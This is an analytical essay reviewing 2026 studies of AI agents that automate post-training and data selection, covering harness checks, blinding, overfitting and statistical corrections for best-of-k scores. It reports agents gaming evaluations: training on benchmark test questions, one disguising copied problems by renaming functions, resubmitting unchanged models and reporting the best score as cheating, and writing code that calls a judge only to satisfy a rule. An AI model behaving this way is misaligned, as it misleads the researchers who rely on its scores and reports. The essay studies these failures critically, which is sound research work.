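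In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the same immigration question and found less cause for concern about beliefs alone. An assigned anti-immigration belief changed the agents' methods but not their overall estimates or conclusions. An explicit instruction to look for supporting results had a much larger effect. It raised the share of Claude Code's runs that supported the hypothesis from 10% to 90%, although the estimates hardly changed.

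The two studies differ in their models and prompts, so it is unclear why only one found an effect of belief. A hypothesis in a plan is probably between a stated belief and an instruction to confirm it. Neither study therefore shows how much it would help to hide the plan from an Analyzer.

The second study suggests that the final verdict also needs protection. The agents that Alizadeh and colleagues told to find support left out the rule for turning estimates into a conclusion. In ADE, the Plan Summarizer gives the verdict and knows the hypothesis. ADE makes this omission harder by requiring the Coordinator to write down the expected and disqualifying results before training. The harness, rather than an agent, also records whether the score is a new best.

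Asking an agent to consider other explanations may not be enough once it has settled on a conclusion. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that declared a hypothesis refuted because no model exceeded 85% accuracy on its artificial data. In its discussion, the agent rightly asked whether this data might be harder than real data. It then dismissed the objection with three irrelevant arguments, even though an earlier version of its data, with a stronger signal, had produced 100% accuracy.

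Medical researchers have studied the same problem in people for much longer. In many trials, the person assessing the patients does not know who received the treatment. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* found practically no effect of this precaution when it pooled objective and subjective outcomes. For subjective yes-or-no outcomes, however, trials without it reported odds ratios 36% more favorable to the treatment. This estimate comes from a single study and has an uncertainty range of 4% to 57%.

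The difference between objective and subjective outcomes supports ADE's choice of which agent not to tell about the hypothesis. Software marks the answers to mathematics problems, and its marks would be the same whatever the hypothesis was. Explaining why a score rose takes much more judgment.

The Analyzer is only partly blind, though. It doesn't see the predicted result, but it does read the script, and a script that replaces repetitive examples makes the idea behind the plan obvious. The Analyzer also runs on the same model as the Coordinator, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may favor the same explanations even without reading the plan.

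Blinding the Analyzer also doesn't prevent bias in the choice of experiments. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) distinguishes bias in interpreting evidence from bias in deciding what evidence to look for. A Coordinator that expects short solutions to help can keep proposing tests that are likely to confirm that expectation. Miao and colleagues saw almost no gap between opposing agents in the first round of analysis, but the gap grew as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next.

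### Checks and instructions

Agents in ADE can only propose actions, and the harness decides whether they take effect. If S is the current state of the search, u an agent's proposal and A(S) the set of actions allowed in that state, the harness applies the rule

S_next = H(S, u), only if u is in A(S)

where H is the harness's procedure for updating the state. When the Plan Summarizer submits new findings, for example, the harness checks that this agent is due to act, that it worked from the right version of the memory, and that the findings refer to existing records.

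The checks on a selection script are stricter. The script must run and return exactly 384 different examples from the pool. If it returns 383 or includes an example from elsewhere, the Builder gets the error and can repair the script. If the repairs fail, the plan still counts as one of the search's attempts and stays in the record. If training crashes, the software must repeat the same experiment, so an agent cannot use the interruption to improve the script.

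A script can pass these checks without being well designed. In the data-selection tasks, Ding and colleagues required scripts to call a judge model when one was available. The best script for programming data called the judge and then ignored its scores. The call was probably there only to satisfy the rule.

The limits on what agents read are weaker. The harness prepares a separate package for each role, leaves the plan out of the Analyzer's, and stores held-out results outside the search. But the paper states that "Agents are instructed to use only supplied inputs", and describes no technical barrier that would stop an Analyzer from opening other files. The harness can check that a finding cites a real record, but not whether the agent also read something it should not have.

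Other rules also depend on agents following their prompts. The Analyzer's prompt instructs it to consider alternative explanations and to treat the Review Worker's judgments as advice. The Coordinator's prompt calls for experiments that can distinguish between competing explanations. An agent can follow these instructions badly and still submit something that passes every check.

### Choosing by in-loop scores alone

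In the mathematics selection task, the in-loop test is the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American school competition. The Engine saves the target model after each pass through the selected data, up to 13 times. Each saved version attempts every problem eight times, and the best version then attempts each problem 32 times. Plans are ranked by the score from these 32 attempts. The same 30 problems therefore determine both when to stop training and which plan ranks highest.

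At the end of the search, the harness selects the plan with the highest in-loop score and freezes the model trained under that plan. Only this model's held-out scores count as the final result. The system may not switch to the second-best plan, even if that plan did better on the held-out tests.

If the Coordinator used results from the held-out tests to revise the data, those tests would no longer be held out. Suppose the frozen model solves 12 of the 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, and the Coordinator learns that it did badly in geometry. The next plan adds geometry examples, and the new model solves 14. Nobody trained the model on the 2025 problems, but the results on them led to the revision. The score of 14 partly reflects how well the new data suits those particular problems, so it no longer shows how the model would do on unfamiliar ones. Even the total score alone can have this effect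 if it determines which revisions are kept.

The same applies to people. In ADE, a human researcher sees the held-out scores and decides whether to adopt a strategy. If the researcher rejects it and starts another search with those results in mind, the new search needs new tests. A test can still be in-loop for one task and held-out for another, as long as no findings pass between the two searches. For example, the 2024 AIME guides the selection of mathematics data in ADE but is a held-out test in two other tasks.

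### Gains on four tasks

In two of the tasks, the agents selected 384 worked solutions from a pool of 3,840 to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in one task to improve its mathematics and in the other to improve its programming. The other two tasks used reinforcement learning to train a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 3,072 mathematics problems. In one, the agents designed the *reward*, the score each attempt receives during training. In the other, they designed the *curriculum*, the order in which the model sees the problems and how often.

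The baselines were a random selection of 384 solutions, a reward for correct answers alone, and a random order of problems. Ding and colleagues ran each task three times with one Coordinator and five plans, and three times with three Coordinators and fifteen plans.

The main measure, Pass@K, is the share of problems the model solves at least once in K attempts. K is 32 for the small competition tests and 3 for the others. A second measure, Average@K, is the share of all attempts that are correct. The table gives the gain in Pass@K over the baseline, averaged over four held-out tests. The best run is the one with the highest in-loop score.

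| Task | Best run, one Coordinator | Mean of three runs, one Coordinator | Best run, three Coordinators | Mean of three runs, three Coordinators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics selection | 5.85 | 2.16 | 3.97 | 2.06 |
| Programming selection | 1.16 | 0.12 | 2.71 | 2.45 |
| Reward design | 2.40 | 1.93 | 2.97 | 2.38 |
| Curriculum | 1.42 | 1.62 | 1.87 | 1.96 |

The abstract gives the largest gains, an average of 5.85 points over the four mathematics tests and 13.34 points on the 2025 AIME. On the AIME, the model solved 14 of the 30 problems at least once, four more than the baseline. On HMMT, another competition test with 30 problems, it solved two more than the baseline. These six problems account for 5.0 of the 5.85 points, because the average gives each test the same weight. The other two tests, which have 500 problems each, together contributed only 0.85 points.

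The other two runs did much worse. One solved 12 of the AIME problems and the other solved 10, the same as the baseline. The weakest run's average over the four held-out tests was slightly below the baseline's. The baseline came from a single random selection, so an unlucky draw could explain some of the difference.

The equal weighting also affects the result for reward design. In the best run with three Coordinators, the model solved five more competition problems than the baseline but 24 fewer of the 500 problems in MATH-500, a broader test. Average Pass@K across the four tests still rose by 2.97 points. Average@K fell slightly, from 7.59 to 7.17, so the model's individual answers were no more reliable.

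The programming selection experiment with three Coordinators provides the best evidence that the agents improved the data. The search used 439 older problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, and the main held-out test used 441 newer ones. On those, the baseline scored 25.85% and the three runs scored 31.52%, 31.07% and 32.20%. All three runs also beat the baseline by at least two points on the four-test average. This gain is much more convincing than four extra competition problems in one run, because it appeared in every run and was measured on hundreds of problems.

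Adding Coordinators raised the average held-out gain for programming but not for mathematics. For mathematics selection, the estimated cost of model calls rose from $62 to $216 per run, but the average gain stayed at about two points. For programming, the average gain rose from 0.12 to 2.45 points with a similar increase in cost.

### How one search reached its best script

Ding and colleagues describe all 15 plans from one of the programming runs. The most successful plan drew on three earlier ones, two of which had lowered at least one of the scores they were meant to improve.

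One Coordinator first selected examples that ask for working code, and the resulting model scored 44.87% on the in-loop test. A review of the examples suggested that some of the reasoning was long and repetitive, so the next plan replaced 43 long examples with medium-length ones. The score fell to 42.82%.

Another Coordinator tried to remove invalid solutions with a judge. The judge passed thousands of candidates and failed none, so the script removed nothing. Compared with an earlier plan, Pass@3 rose from 42.14% to 42.60%, but Average@3 fell from 29.76% to 28.78%. The success criteria set in advance did not allow such a fall, so the small gain in Pass@3 did not count as a success.

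The winning plan combined these findings by going back to the first selection and replacing repetitive examples with less repetitive ones of about the same length. The script measured repetition by looking for sequences of 16 words that had already appeared in the same reasoning, so it did not need the judge's scores. The plan scored 48.06%. The training data's total length changed by only 56 tokens out of about 2.66 million, so the gain did not come from training on more text.

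The agents separated two explanations, length and repetition, and tested one while holding the other nearly constant. This is better research than changing a ratio and keeping whatever scores highest. But each plan had only one training run, so part of the 3.19-point gain may be luck, and the Average@3 score rose by only 0.53 points.

The next results give some reason for doubt. Four later plans were meant to improve the winning selection, but all four scored lower, between 43.74% and 45.56%. One of them only replaced examples whose prompts contained a leftover marker for a missing image. This change seemed harmless, and a closely related selection had contained just 22 such examples, but the score was 2.5 points lower.

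In-loop scores also exaggerated the differences between runs. The winning selections from the three runs scored 43.28%, 46.01% and 48.06% on the older problems, a range of almost five points. On the newer problems, they scored within about one point of each other. The selection with the highest in-loop score was also the best on the newer problems, but its lead over the second-best shrank from 2.05 points to 0.68.

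### What feedback the agents need

Ding and colleagues also tried four simpler systems on mathematics selection. In the *scores-only* system, the Coordinator saw earlier plans and their scores but no analysis. In the *raw-records* system, it could also read each experiment's records but had to interpret them itself. The *no-memory* system developed five selections, each without learning from the others' results. In the *single-agent* system, one agent planned, wrote the scripts and analyzed the records in a continuous session.

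| System | In-loop Pass@32 | Held-out Pass@K, four tests | Held-out Average@K, four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 43.33 | 59.73 | 43.61 |
| Scores only | 46.67 | 60.12 | 43.55 |
| Raw records | 50.00 | 60.57 | 43.19 |
| No memory | 50.00 | 62.83 | 44.09 |
| Single agent | 50.00 | 62.97 | 42.75 |
| Full ADE, one Coordinator | 56.67 | 65.58 | 45.32 |

Full ADE came first on all three measures. But each agent system was run three times, and the table shows only the run with the best in-loop score. The appendix gives all three runs for full ADE but only the best one for each alternative, so readers cannot tell how much each alternative's results varied between runs.

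ADE's runs varied more than the alternatives differed from one another. Its three held-out Pass@K scores were 60.47, 65.58 and 59.63, while the best runs of the four alternatives ranged from 60.12 to 62.97. ADE's strongest run led the in-loop test by 6.67 points, a difference of two test problems. Without that run, ADE's next-best run would have tied three of the alternatives on the in-loop test and fallen behind three on the held-out average.

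The comparison therefore shows that the full system found the best selection in this set of runs, but not that it would usually do better. The case for feedback is also less clear, because the no-memory system, which didn't use any results to revise its selections, beat both the scores-only and raw-records systems on the held-out tests.

The comparison also can't show which part of ADE helped. The scores-only and raw-records systems both lack the Analyzer, the Review Worker and the written research memory. The single-agent system changes both the division of roles and the memory. The direct test of blind analysis would be to keep the full system but show the Analyzer the plan. None of the alternatives does this, and the test would need many more than three runs per version.

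### Rising in-loop scores and falling held-out scores

During each search, Ding and colleagues also tracked the current leading model's held-out scores, which the agents did not see. For mathematics selection with three Coordinators, the average held-out score on the 2025 AIME peaked at 46.67%. It then fell to 41.11%, while the average in-loop score rose from 47.78% to 54.44%.

Across the three runs, the leading models' combined score rose from 43 to 49 out of 90 problems on the in-loop test but fell from 42 to 37 out of 90 on the held-out test. The agents' later choices apparently did not improve performance on unfamiliar problems and may have worsened it, even though the in-loop scores suggested steady progress. The final models still solved more held-out problems on average than the random baseline, which solved 10 of 30.

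Ding and colleagues consider this consistent with overfitting, in which the search adapts to the problems used for feedback. A difference of five problems over three runs could also be largely chance. The section on repeated searches discusses how to tell the two apart.

Stopping the search at the held-out peak and keeping the model that scored 46.67% would mean using the 2025 problems to choose the model, so the score would no longer be a fair estimate of its ability. A developer who wants to stop early needs one set of problems to guide the search, another to decide when to stop, and a third for the final result.

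## Chance and overfitting in repeated searches

An agent that makes ten attempts and reports the best one will usually report a score that is too high, even if it follows every rule. Each score depends partly on chance, so the highest-scoring attempt is probably both better and luckier than most. A second model trained on the same data would most likely score lower.

A search can also overfit to the questions used for feedback. Repeating the training run exposes luck, but only new questions expose overfitting.

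### The best of ten random selections

Random selection involves no skill, so its results show how much luck alone can achieve. In Curation-Bench, Kang and colleagues trained models on ten random selections of 10,000 examples. The scores averaged 31.9, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 0.3. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best of k attempts is

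E(best of k) = μ + c(k) · σ

where μ is the average, σ is the standard deviation and c(k) depends only on the number of attempts.

| Attempts | c(k) | Expected best random selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 31.9 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 32.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 32.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 32.4 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 32.6 |

The best of the ten random selections scored 32.5. There is about a one in five chance of a score at least that high, so the formula fits well enough.

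The agents also had ten attempts per session, so they should be compared with 32.4 rather than 31.9. This reduces Claude Code's advantage from 1.8 points to 1.3, Codex's from 1.4 to 0.9, and Kimi K2.5's from 0.9 to 0.4. Luck could therefore explain about a quarter of Claude Code's gain and half of Kimi's. Kang and colleagues make nearly the same correction in their main comparison by measuring each agent against the best random run.

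Gains from longer searches also need to be corrected for luck. Kang and colleagues suggest extra rounds as a way to use computing power when new data is scarce, because sessions of up to 50 rounds did better on average. Going from ten attempts to 50 adds 0.2 points by luck alone, so only a larger rise is evidence of a better search. In their rewriting experiments, the longer sessions added 0.6 points with the Qwen3.5-9B tool and 0.8 with Gemma3-4B, while luck would add only about 0.1 in each case. The longer searches probably helped, although two of Claude Code's selection sessions with identical instructions differed by 1.5 points.

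Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.55. Even at 0.55, the expected best of 50 random selections would be 33.1, well below Claude Code's average. The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and equally good. But attempts are far from independent when an agent changes 500 of its 10,000 examples, and some of its policies really are better than others.

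The ten scores in the Claude Code session that Kang and colleagues printed in full average 33.1, with a standard deviation of 0.53. Random selection produces less spread than that, so some of the differences between rounds were probably real. If chance contributes a standard deviation of 0.3, as before, it accounts for about a third of the variance. On this rough calculation, the best guess for the winning selection's true quality is two thirds of the way from the average to its recorded score of 33.74, or about 33.5.

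Another reason the average of all ten rounds is useful is that it includes the failures, so picking the best round cannot inflate it. The average was 0.7 points above the random selection in the same session, which is good evidence that the agent did better than guessing.

### Four agents on six benchmarks

In July 2026, Meng, Du and colleagues published *RSIBench-Data*, a larger test of how agents use feedback. They ran Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and with Sonnet 5, and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and with GPT-5.6 Terra. Each agent prepared data for six benchmarks, one at a time. Three are versions of SWE-bench, in which a model tries to resolve reported problems in real software projects. The others are Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and AIME 2026 (competition mathematics).

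The target model was always Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, a pretrained model without fine-tuning. For each benchmark, an agent had 16 hours and could spend $500 on training and sampling. In each attempt, it submitted a file of example conversations and a few training settings from a permitted list. A shared service then fine-tuned the original model with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. The agent could not submit its own training code or change the tests.

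Agents could build training examples from public task collections and have Claude Opus 4.8 write the solutions, but they could not train on the test tasks or their answers. After each attempt, an agent received the score, the trained model's attempts at the test tasks, and any errors. At the end, the agent picked one *checkpoint*, a saved version of the trained model, and the service tested it again for the official score.

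| Benchmark | Untrained | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 12.0 | 46.0 | 35.0 | 33.0 | 42.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 7.0 | 5.0 | 22.0 | 15.0 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 1.1 | 10.1 | 5.6 | 20.2 | 12.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 61.0 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 65.0 | 64.0 |
| AIME 2026 | 30.0 | 40.8 | 49.2 | 53.3 | 33.3 |

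The agents' data improved the model in 20 of the 24 combinations and made it worse in the other four. A different agent came first on each of the three versions of SWE-bench, so success on one kind of software task did not predict success on another.

Meng and colleagues emphasize that a later attempt beat the first valid one in 14 of the 24 searches (58.33%). They also emphasize that, of the 23 searches in which the agent continued after reaching its best score, 18 (78.26%) ended with a lower-scoring attempt. The other five ended in a tie with the best. They conclude that agents can make discoveries but do not improve reliably.

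The second figure is weak evidence for this. No attempt can beat the best score in its search, so a search that continues after reaching that score must end with an equal or lower one. Agents that chose data at random would produce the same pattern.

The first figure is more informative, but it needs a comparison with chance. With n equally good attempts, a later one beats the first with probability 1 − 1/n. The searches had between 2 and 15 valid attempts, with a median of 4.5, so luck alone would produce a better later attempt in 65% to 84% of them. In fact, a later attempt beat the first in 58% of searches. Tied scores lower this figure, and stopping early after a good start can too, so it doesn't show whether feedback made the data better or worse.

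The size of some improvements is better evidence. The median gain from the first attempt to the best was 25.42 points on AIME, which is far too large to be luck, but only 4 points on GPQA Diamond.

Even a large gain over the first attempt may only undo damage that attempt did to the model. When Claude Code with Sonnet 5 trained a model for AIME, the model scored below 15% in each of the first eight valid attempts, although it had scored 30% before training. The ninth attempt reached 55%. In a separate experiment, an agent running on Kimi K2.6 tried to improve the same model on SWE-bench Pro. Its first evaluated attempt scored 8%, partly because its conversion script had dropped the results of tool calls. Later attempts reached 21%, still below the 33% the model scored without training.

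The Kimi agent's best attempt, at 22%, used a single 39-token example, one training step and a negligible learning rate. Such training should hardly change the model, so the 11-point shortfall suggests that something besides the data also lowered the scores. Meng and colleagues instead attribute the result to an already capable target model and an agent that was not good enough at research.

### Strong and weak runs

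Meng and colleagues also found that agents in the more successful searches identified what the target model lacked, checked examples with something more reliable than a model's judgment, matched the training examples to the behavior being tested, and kept the best checkpoint. In the less successful searches, agents misread the model's failures, trained it on the wrong kind of behavior, or kept revising a good dataset until it got worse.

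In one successful search on SWE-bench Pro, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol began with training data made up of repairs that had passed their tests. It noticed that the trained model often failed to finish tasks properly, so it added examples of reviewing and submitting changes. The score rose from 3% to 8%. It then fell to 7% with artificial finishing steps and rose to 9% with real submissions from successful attempts. The explanation makes sense, but the difference between artificial and real submissions was only two tasks out of 100.

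A comparison on SWE-bench Verified is more convincing. Training on only the final action of each trajectory gave 39%, while two other versions of the data gave 8% and 9%. The training settings also changed, so the choice of action may not fully explain the gap. The researchers also looked for these patterns after they knew the scores, which makes it easy to see a correct diagnosis in every success. They describe the patterns as observations, not proven causes.

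### Testing twice on the same tasks

Ding and colleagues object that RSIBench-Data uses the same tasks to choose checkpoints and to compute the official scores. Meng and colleagues acknowledge this in their limitations and say that the scores do not establish how well the models would do on held-out tasks.

The official test is still useful because it runs the chosen checkpoint again. A checkpoint that scored highest because of lucky answers should lose its advantage the second time. Across the 12 searches on GPQA, AIME and Terminal-Bench, the two scores for the same checkpoint differed by 3.89 points on average, and the second score was sometimes higher and sometimes lower. One GPQA checkpoint, which Claude Code with Sonnet 5 had chosen as its best result, dropped from 64% to 52% and did worse than the untrained model.

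A difference of this size implies that a single test result typically varies by three to four points, so the best score from four or five attempts would be about four points too high on average. The repeated test corrects for that, but not for overfitting. The agents could read the model's attempts at these particular tasks and design examples around its mistakes, which would raise its score on the official test.

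Overfitting matters most for small gains. It could explain part of the rise from 12% to 46% on SWE-bench Verified, but it seems unlikely to explain most of it, because the agents had no access to the answers for training. It could more easily explain an improvement from 61% to 65% on GPQA. The ranking of the agents is also uncertain, because Meng and colleagues report only one run for each combination.

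Testing the final checkpoints on unused benchmark tasks would have partly shown how much of each gain carried over, without writing new tasks. Four of the benchmarks used fixed subsets of 100 tasks, which left 400 unused tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 200 in Multilingual, 631 in Pro and 98 in GPQA Diamond. Running some of them would have required more of the resource-intensive sandboxed tests that had already limited the study.

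### Better execution of the same strategy

Additional attempts help most when they differ from one another. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 1,338 trajectories from PostTrainBench, where agents fine-tune small models and control both the data and the training. They separated *strategy*, meaning the training algorithm, the kind of data source and the order of training stages, from *execution*, which covers bug fixes, data formatting and settings such as the learning rate.

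Agents changed strategy between consecutive training runs in only 74 of 3,557 cases, or 2.1%. Their first strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Whatever the benchmark, Claude Code usually began by fine-tuning all of the model's weights, while Codex usually began by training a small number of them. Even on AIME 2025, where final scores stayed close to zero, no agent changed strategy in more than about 11% of cases. Switching from one ready-made dataset to another seems to count as execution rather than a change of strategy, so the 2.1% probably understates how often agents changed the data.

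The researchers then gave Claude Code with Opus 4.6 a journal of past experiments, a library of training advice and a second agent that diagnosed its checkpoints. The target model's average over three benchmarks rose from 33.3 to 48.6. But Claude Code followed all 22 suggestions about execution and none of the 21 about strategy. In one run it wrote a script for reinforcement learning, as the second agent had recommended, but never launched it.

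Letting the agent work longer mostly produced attempts similar to its earlier ones. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the agent's token budget. The last 11 million tokens added 2.1 points, less than the 3.8-point variation between runs. An agent that keeps making slight changes to one approach gets more chances at a lucky score without exploring many other approaches.

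Lim and colleagues went back to the middle of a finished run, told the agent to use a different strategy and gave it the budget the original run had left at that point. The new branch beat the original on all three benchmarks, by 17.44 points on GSM8K. When they only asked the agent to reconsider, without suggesting an alternative, it chose to continue as before every time.

The experiment shows that the agent could carry out a better strategy, but the researchers chose when it should switch and which strategy it should switch to. They tried only one switch per benchmark, all with the same small target model. It remains unclear how often switching would help if the person giving the instruction did not already know how the original run had ended.

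### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner, with Anthropic and UC Berkeley, had agents search for ways to make models safer. The study covers ten failures: sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the data a model reads), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) and concealing uncertainty.

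For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a target model with two to seven billion parameters. They could change the training method as well as the data. The score was a geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, so it fell to zero if any one of them did not improve. Agents never saw the test examples. A method failed if it clearly reduced the model's general abilities.

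The team separated its tests more carefully than most of the studies described so far. For each failure, a held-out benchmark measured the same behavior in a different setting. For deception, for example, the agents worked on parts of the MASK benchmark, and the team tested the result on DeceptionBench. The top method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures. The team then used this benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it was no longer an independent test of the chosen one. For an independent test, the team used Petri audits, in which one model invents conversations to provoke the bad behavior and a judge rates the responses. The team also tried the methods on larger models. The chosen methods did better than no training in almost all of these audits.

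Audits of lower-ranked methods show that the final part of a search can add little. On deception, where lower Petri scores are better, the untrained model scored 7.5. A method near the bottom of the ranking scored 8.1, one near the middle 5.4 and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, scores improved by 5.3 points from the bottom of the ranking to the middle, but by only 0.4 from the middle to the top. The team audited only four methods for each of two failures, and notes that it could have missed small further gains.

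When agents worked on just one benchmark, they overfitted badly. A method for prompt injection achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on the benchmark the agents had used. On two other benchmarks it achieved 2.0% and −11.9%, so the model got worse on the second.

### How much the data contributed

Most of these results do not isolate the effect of changing the training data, but one experiment on sycophancy does. The team limited some agents to ordinary supervised fine-tuning and compared the best methods from those agents with the best from agents that could change anything.

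| What the agents could use | Share of possible improvement achieved |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on public data | 6.0% |
| Fine-tuning on any data they could build | 4.5% |
| The same, plus a term that keeps outputs close to a copy of the original model's | 18.7% |
| Any training method | 26.4% |

Letting agents build data helped little unless the training objective also changed. Each row comes from one search on a single two-billion-parameter model, so the order of the first two rows is weak evidence of which method is better. The team also compared these methods only on benchmarks used within the search loop.

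A second experiment, on a much stronger model, was more favorable to changing the data. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 by creating training data, but could not change the training method. It tested more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best, with about 2,400 examples, reached a Petri score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. But the 65% is the best of more than 50 attempts on the same test that guided the search, and the study reports no held-out test for this model.

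The comparison with people has a similar problem. The team collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety, who could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers worked on. However, the researchers could not see results or revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 methods. The team calls that score "biased upwards" and does not treat the result as a direct comparison.

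There were far fewer human ideas than agent ideas, only about four per failure. Even if the two groups were equally good on average and equally varied, the expected best of 150 agent ideas would be about 1.6 standard deviations above the expected best of four human ideas. Part of that gap would be a real advantage, since producing and testing 150 ideas is a good way to find a better one, and the rest would be luck.

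Some agents tried to exploit luck. A monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 trajectories, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a better score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Running the same model again is good practice when the agent averages the scores, but reporting only the highest score is cheating.

### Remedies and what they cost

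Repeating training runs is the most direct protection against luck, but small differences take many runs to confirm. If scores vary by 0.3 points between runs, as with random selection in Curation-Bench, a developer comparing two datasets needs about eight runs on each before a difference of 0.3 points is twice its standard error. A difference of one point would pass the same test with a single run on each. It therefore makes sense to repeat only the few best candidates, using new seeds, and to leave the original winning scores out of the reported averages. Retraining three candidates four times each still takes 12 runs, more than a ten-round search.

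Repeated runs can also help separate luck from overfitting when in-loop scores rise and held-out scores fall, as happened in one of Ding and colleagues' mathematics tasks. Ding and colleagues could retrain several models on the selection that was leading when held-out scores peaked and several on the final selection, then test all of them on the in-loop and held-out problems. If the final selection no longer beat the earlier one on the in-loop problems, its lead was luck. If it still did but was worse on the held-out problems, the search had overfitted.

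Fresh test questions are the only reliable check for overfitting, but a small set gives an imprecise estimate. For a model that solves about half the questions, the standard error is about nine percentage points with 30 questions and about two with 500. Researchers have to write new questions or set some aside at the start. Setting them aside leaves fewer for the agent's feedback, which makes that feedback noisier. The test questions also need replacing once their results have guided a decision.

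Limiting how often the agent sees a score reduces both problems. It only partly reduces the effect of luck, because most of the inflation comes from the first few attempts. Cutting a search from 50 scores to ten lowers the expected inflation from 2.25 standard deviations to 1.54. A limit can also prevent real discoveries, such as Sonnet 5's success on AIME at the ninth valid attempt. A developer could instead let the agent continue but have the harness report an improvement only when it exceeds the usual variation between runs.

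Keeping the best checkpoint requires only storage and protects the final model from later mistakes. In the 12 searches that Meng and colleagues checked, the agents always submitted a checkpoint with the best score they had seen. On Terminal-Bench, however, the agents still spent between $24 and $97 each after reaching their best score, without improving on it. Keeping the best checkpoint also doesn't make its score trustworthy, because choosing the highest score inflates it. The developer can keep the winning model but should test it again before reporting how good it is.

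## Test questions in the training data and other shortcuts

Repeated searches can overfit even when the agent breaks no rules. An agent can raise a score much faster by putting the test questions into the training data. The target model then memorizes the answers, and its score no longer measures whether it can solve similar problems. Close paraphrases of the questions can have a similar effect.

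Data made to fit the test's format is harder to classify. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, for example, medical data taught a model to end its answers with an option letter. Such data is useful to anyone who needs answers in that form, but learning the form does not teach the model more about the subject.

Contamination can also be accidental, as when an agent downloads a popular public dataset that happens to contain test questions. The score is misleading whether or not the contamination is deliberate, but an agent that knowingly breaks the rules, for instance by copying the test file, may also disguise what it did.

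### PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents far more freedom than most of the experiments described so far. In each run, an agent had to improve one of four pretrained models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, on one of seven benchmarks. The agent was given one GPU, ten hours, unrestricted internet access and a script that scored the model on the benchmark, but no training data or starter code.

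The benchmarks covered mathematics (AIME 2025 and GSM8K), science (GPQA), programming (HumanEval), function calling (BFCL), creative writing (part of Arena-Hard) and health advice (part of HealthBench). Agents could look at the test questions but could not train on them or their answers. They also could not change the scoring script or fine-tune any model other than the one they had received. For some benchmarks, the script needed a key to OpenAI's paid service, which agents could not use for anything else.

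| Model or agent | Weighted average (%) |
|---|---|
| Pretrained models | 7.5 |
| Trained by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9 |
| Pretrained models, with worked examples in the prompt | 18.1 |
| Trained by GPT-5.2 | 21.4 |
| Trained by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.6 |
| Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 |
| Developers' own fine-tuned versions | 51.1 |

Much of the improvement probably came from learning the format. On GPQA, the pretrained models scored 8.5%, well below the 25% that guessing would give. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt, without any training, raised the overall average by 10.6 points, two thirds of the gain from Opus 4.6's training. Rank and colleagues expect that an agent could reach about 30% just by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers.

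The largest gain was on BFCL, where a model must write a function call with exactly the right arguments. Opus 4.6 raised the average there from 1.5% to 75.9%, which accounts for about a third of its overall improvement. The best single result was also on BFCL, where GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own fine-tuned version. However, the same agent trained on BFCL's test data with three of the four target models, so the reliability of this result depends on the check that cleared it.

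### Violations by type and agent

Rank and colleagues used a judge model to look for violations. Among the agents they added in a later round of testing, the judge flagged 23 cases of contamination by five agents and none by the sixth, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers describe four types of contamination but don't give a count for each.

| What the agent did | Example |
|---|---|
| Trained on the test set directly | MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions and repeated them ten times |
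| Copied test questions into its own script | Opus 4.6 labeled two examples as exact BFCL questions |
| Wrote examples to match the test | Kimi K2.5 read the HealthBench files and copied their mix of themes and grading criteria |
| Used a public dataset derived from the test | Opus 4.6 loaded a programming collection that contained HumanEval problems |

Some of the contamination was clearly deliberate. MiniMax M2.5 wrote in a code comment that it was repeating the questions to overfit to GPQA. Opus 4.6 once renamed the functions in copied problems but left the logic and tests unchanged. Loading the programming collection could have been an accident, since its name does not include "HumanEval". GPT-5.1 Codex Max's violations on BFCL may also have been accidental, because the public copy of the benchmark stores its test questions under the label "train".

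Writing examples to match the test is the least clear case, because benchmarks differ on whether it is allowed. Opus 4.6 looked up which BFCL questions its model had failed and wrote training data for them. Rank and colleagues count this as contamination, but RSIBench-Data gave agents the model's attempts at the test tasks so that they could learn from its mistakes.

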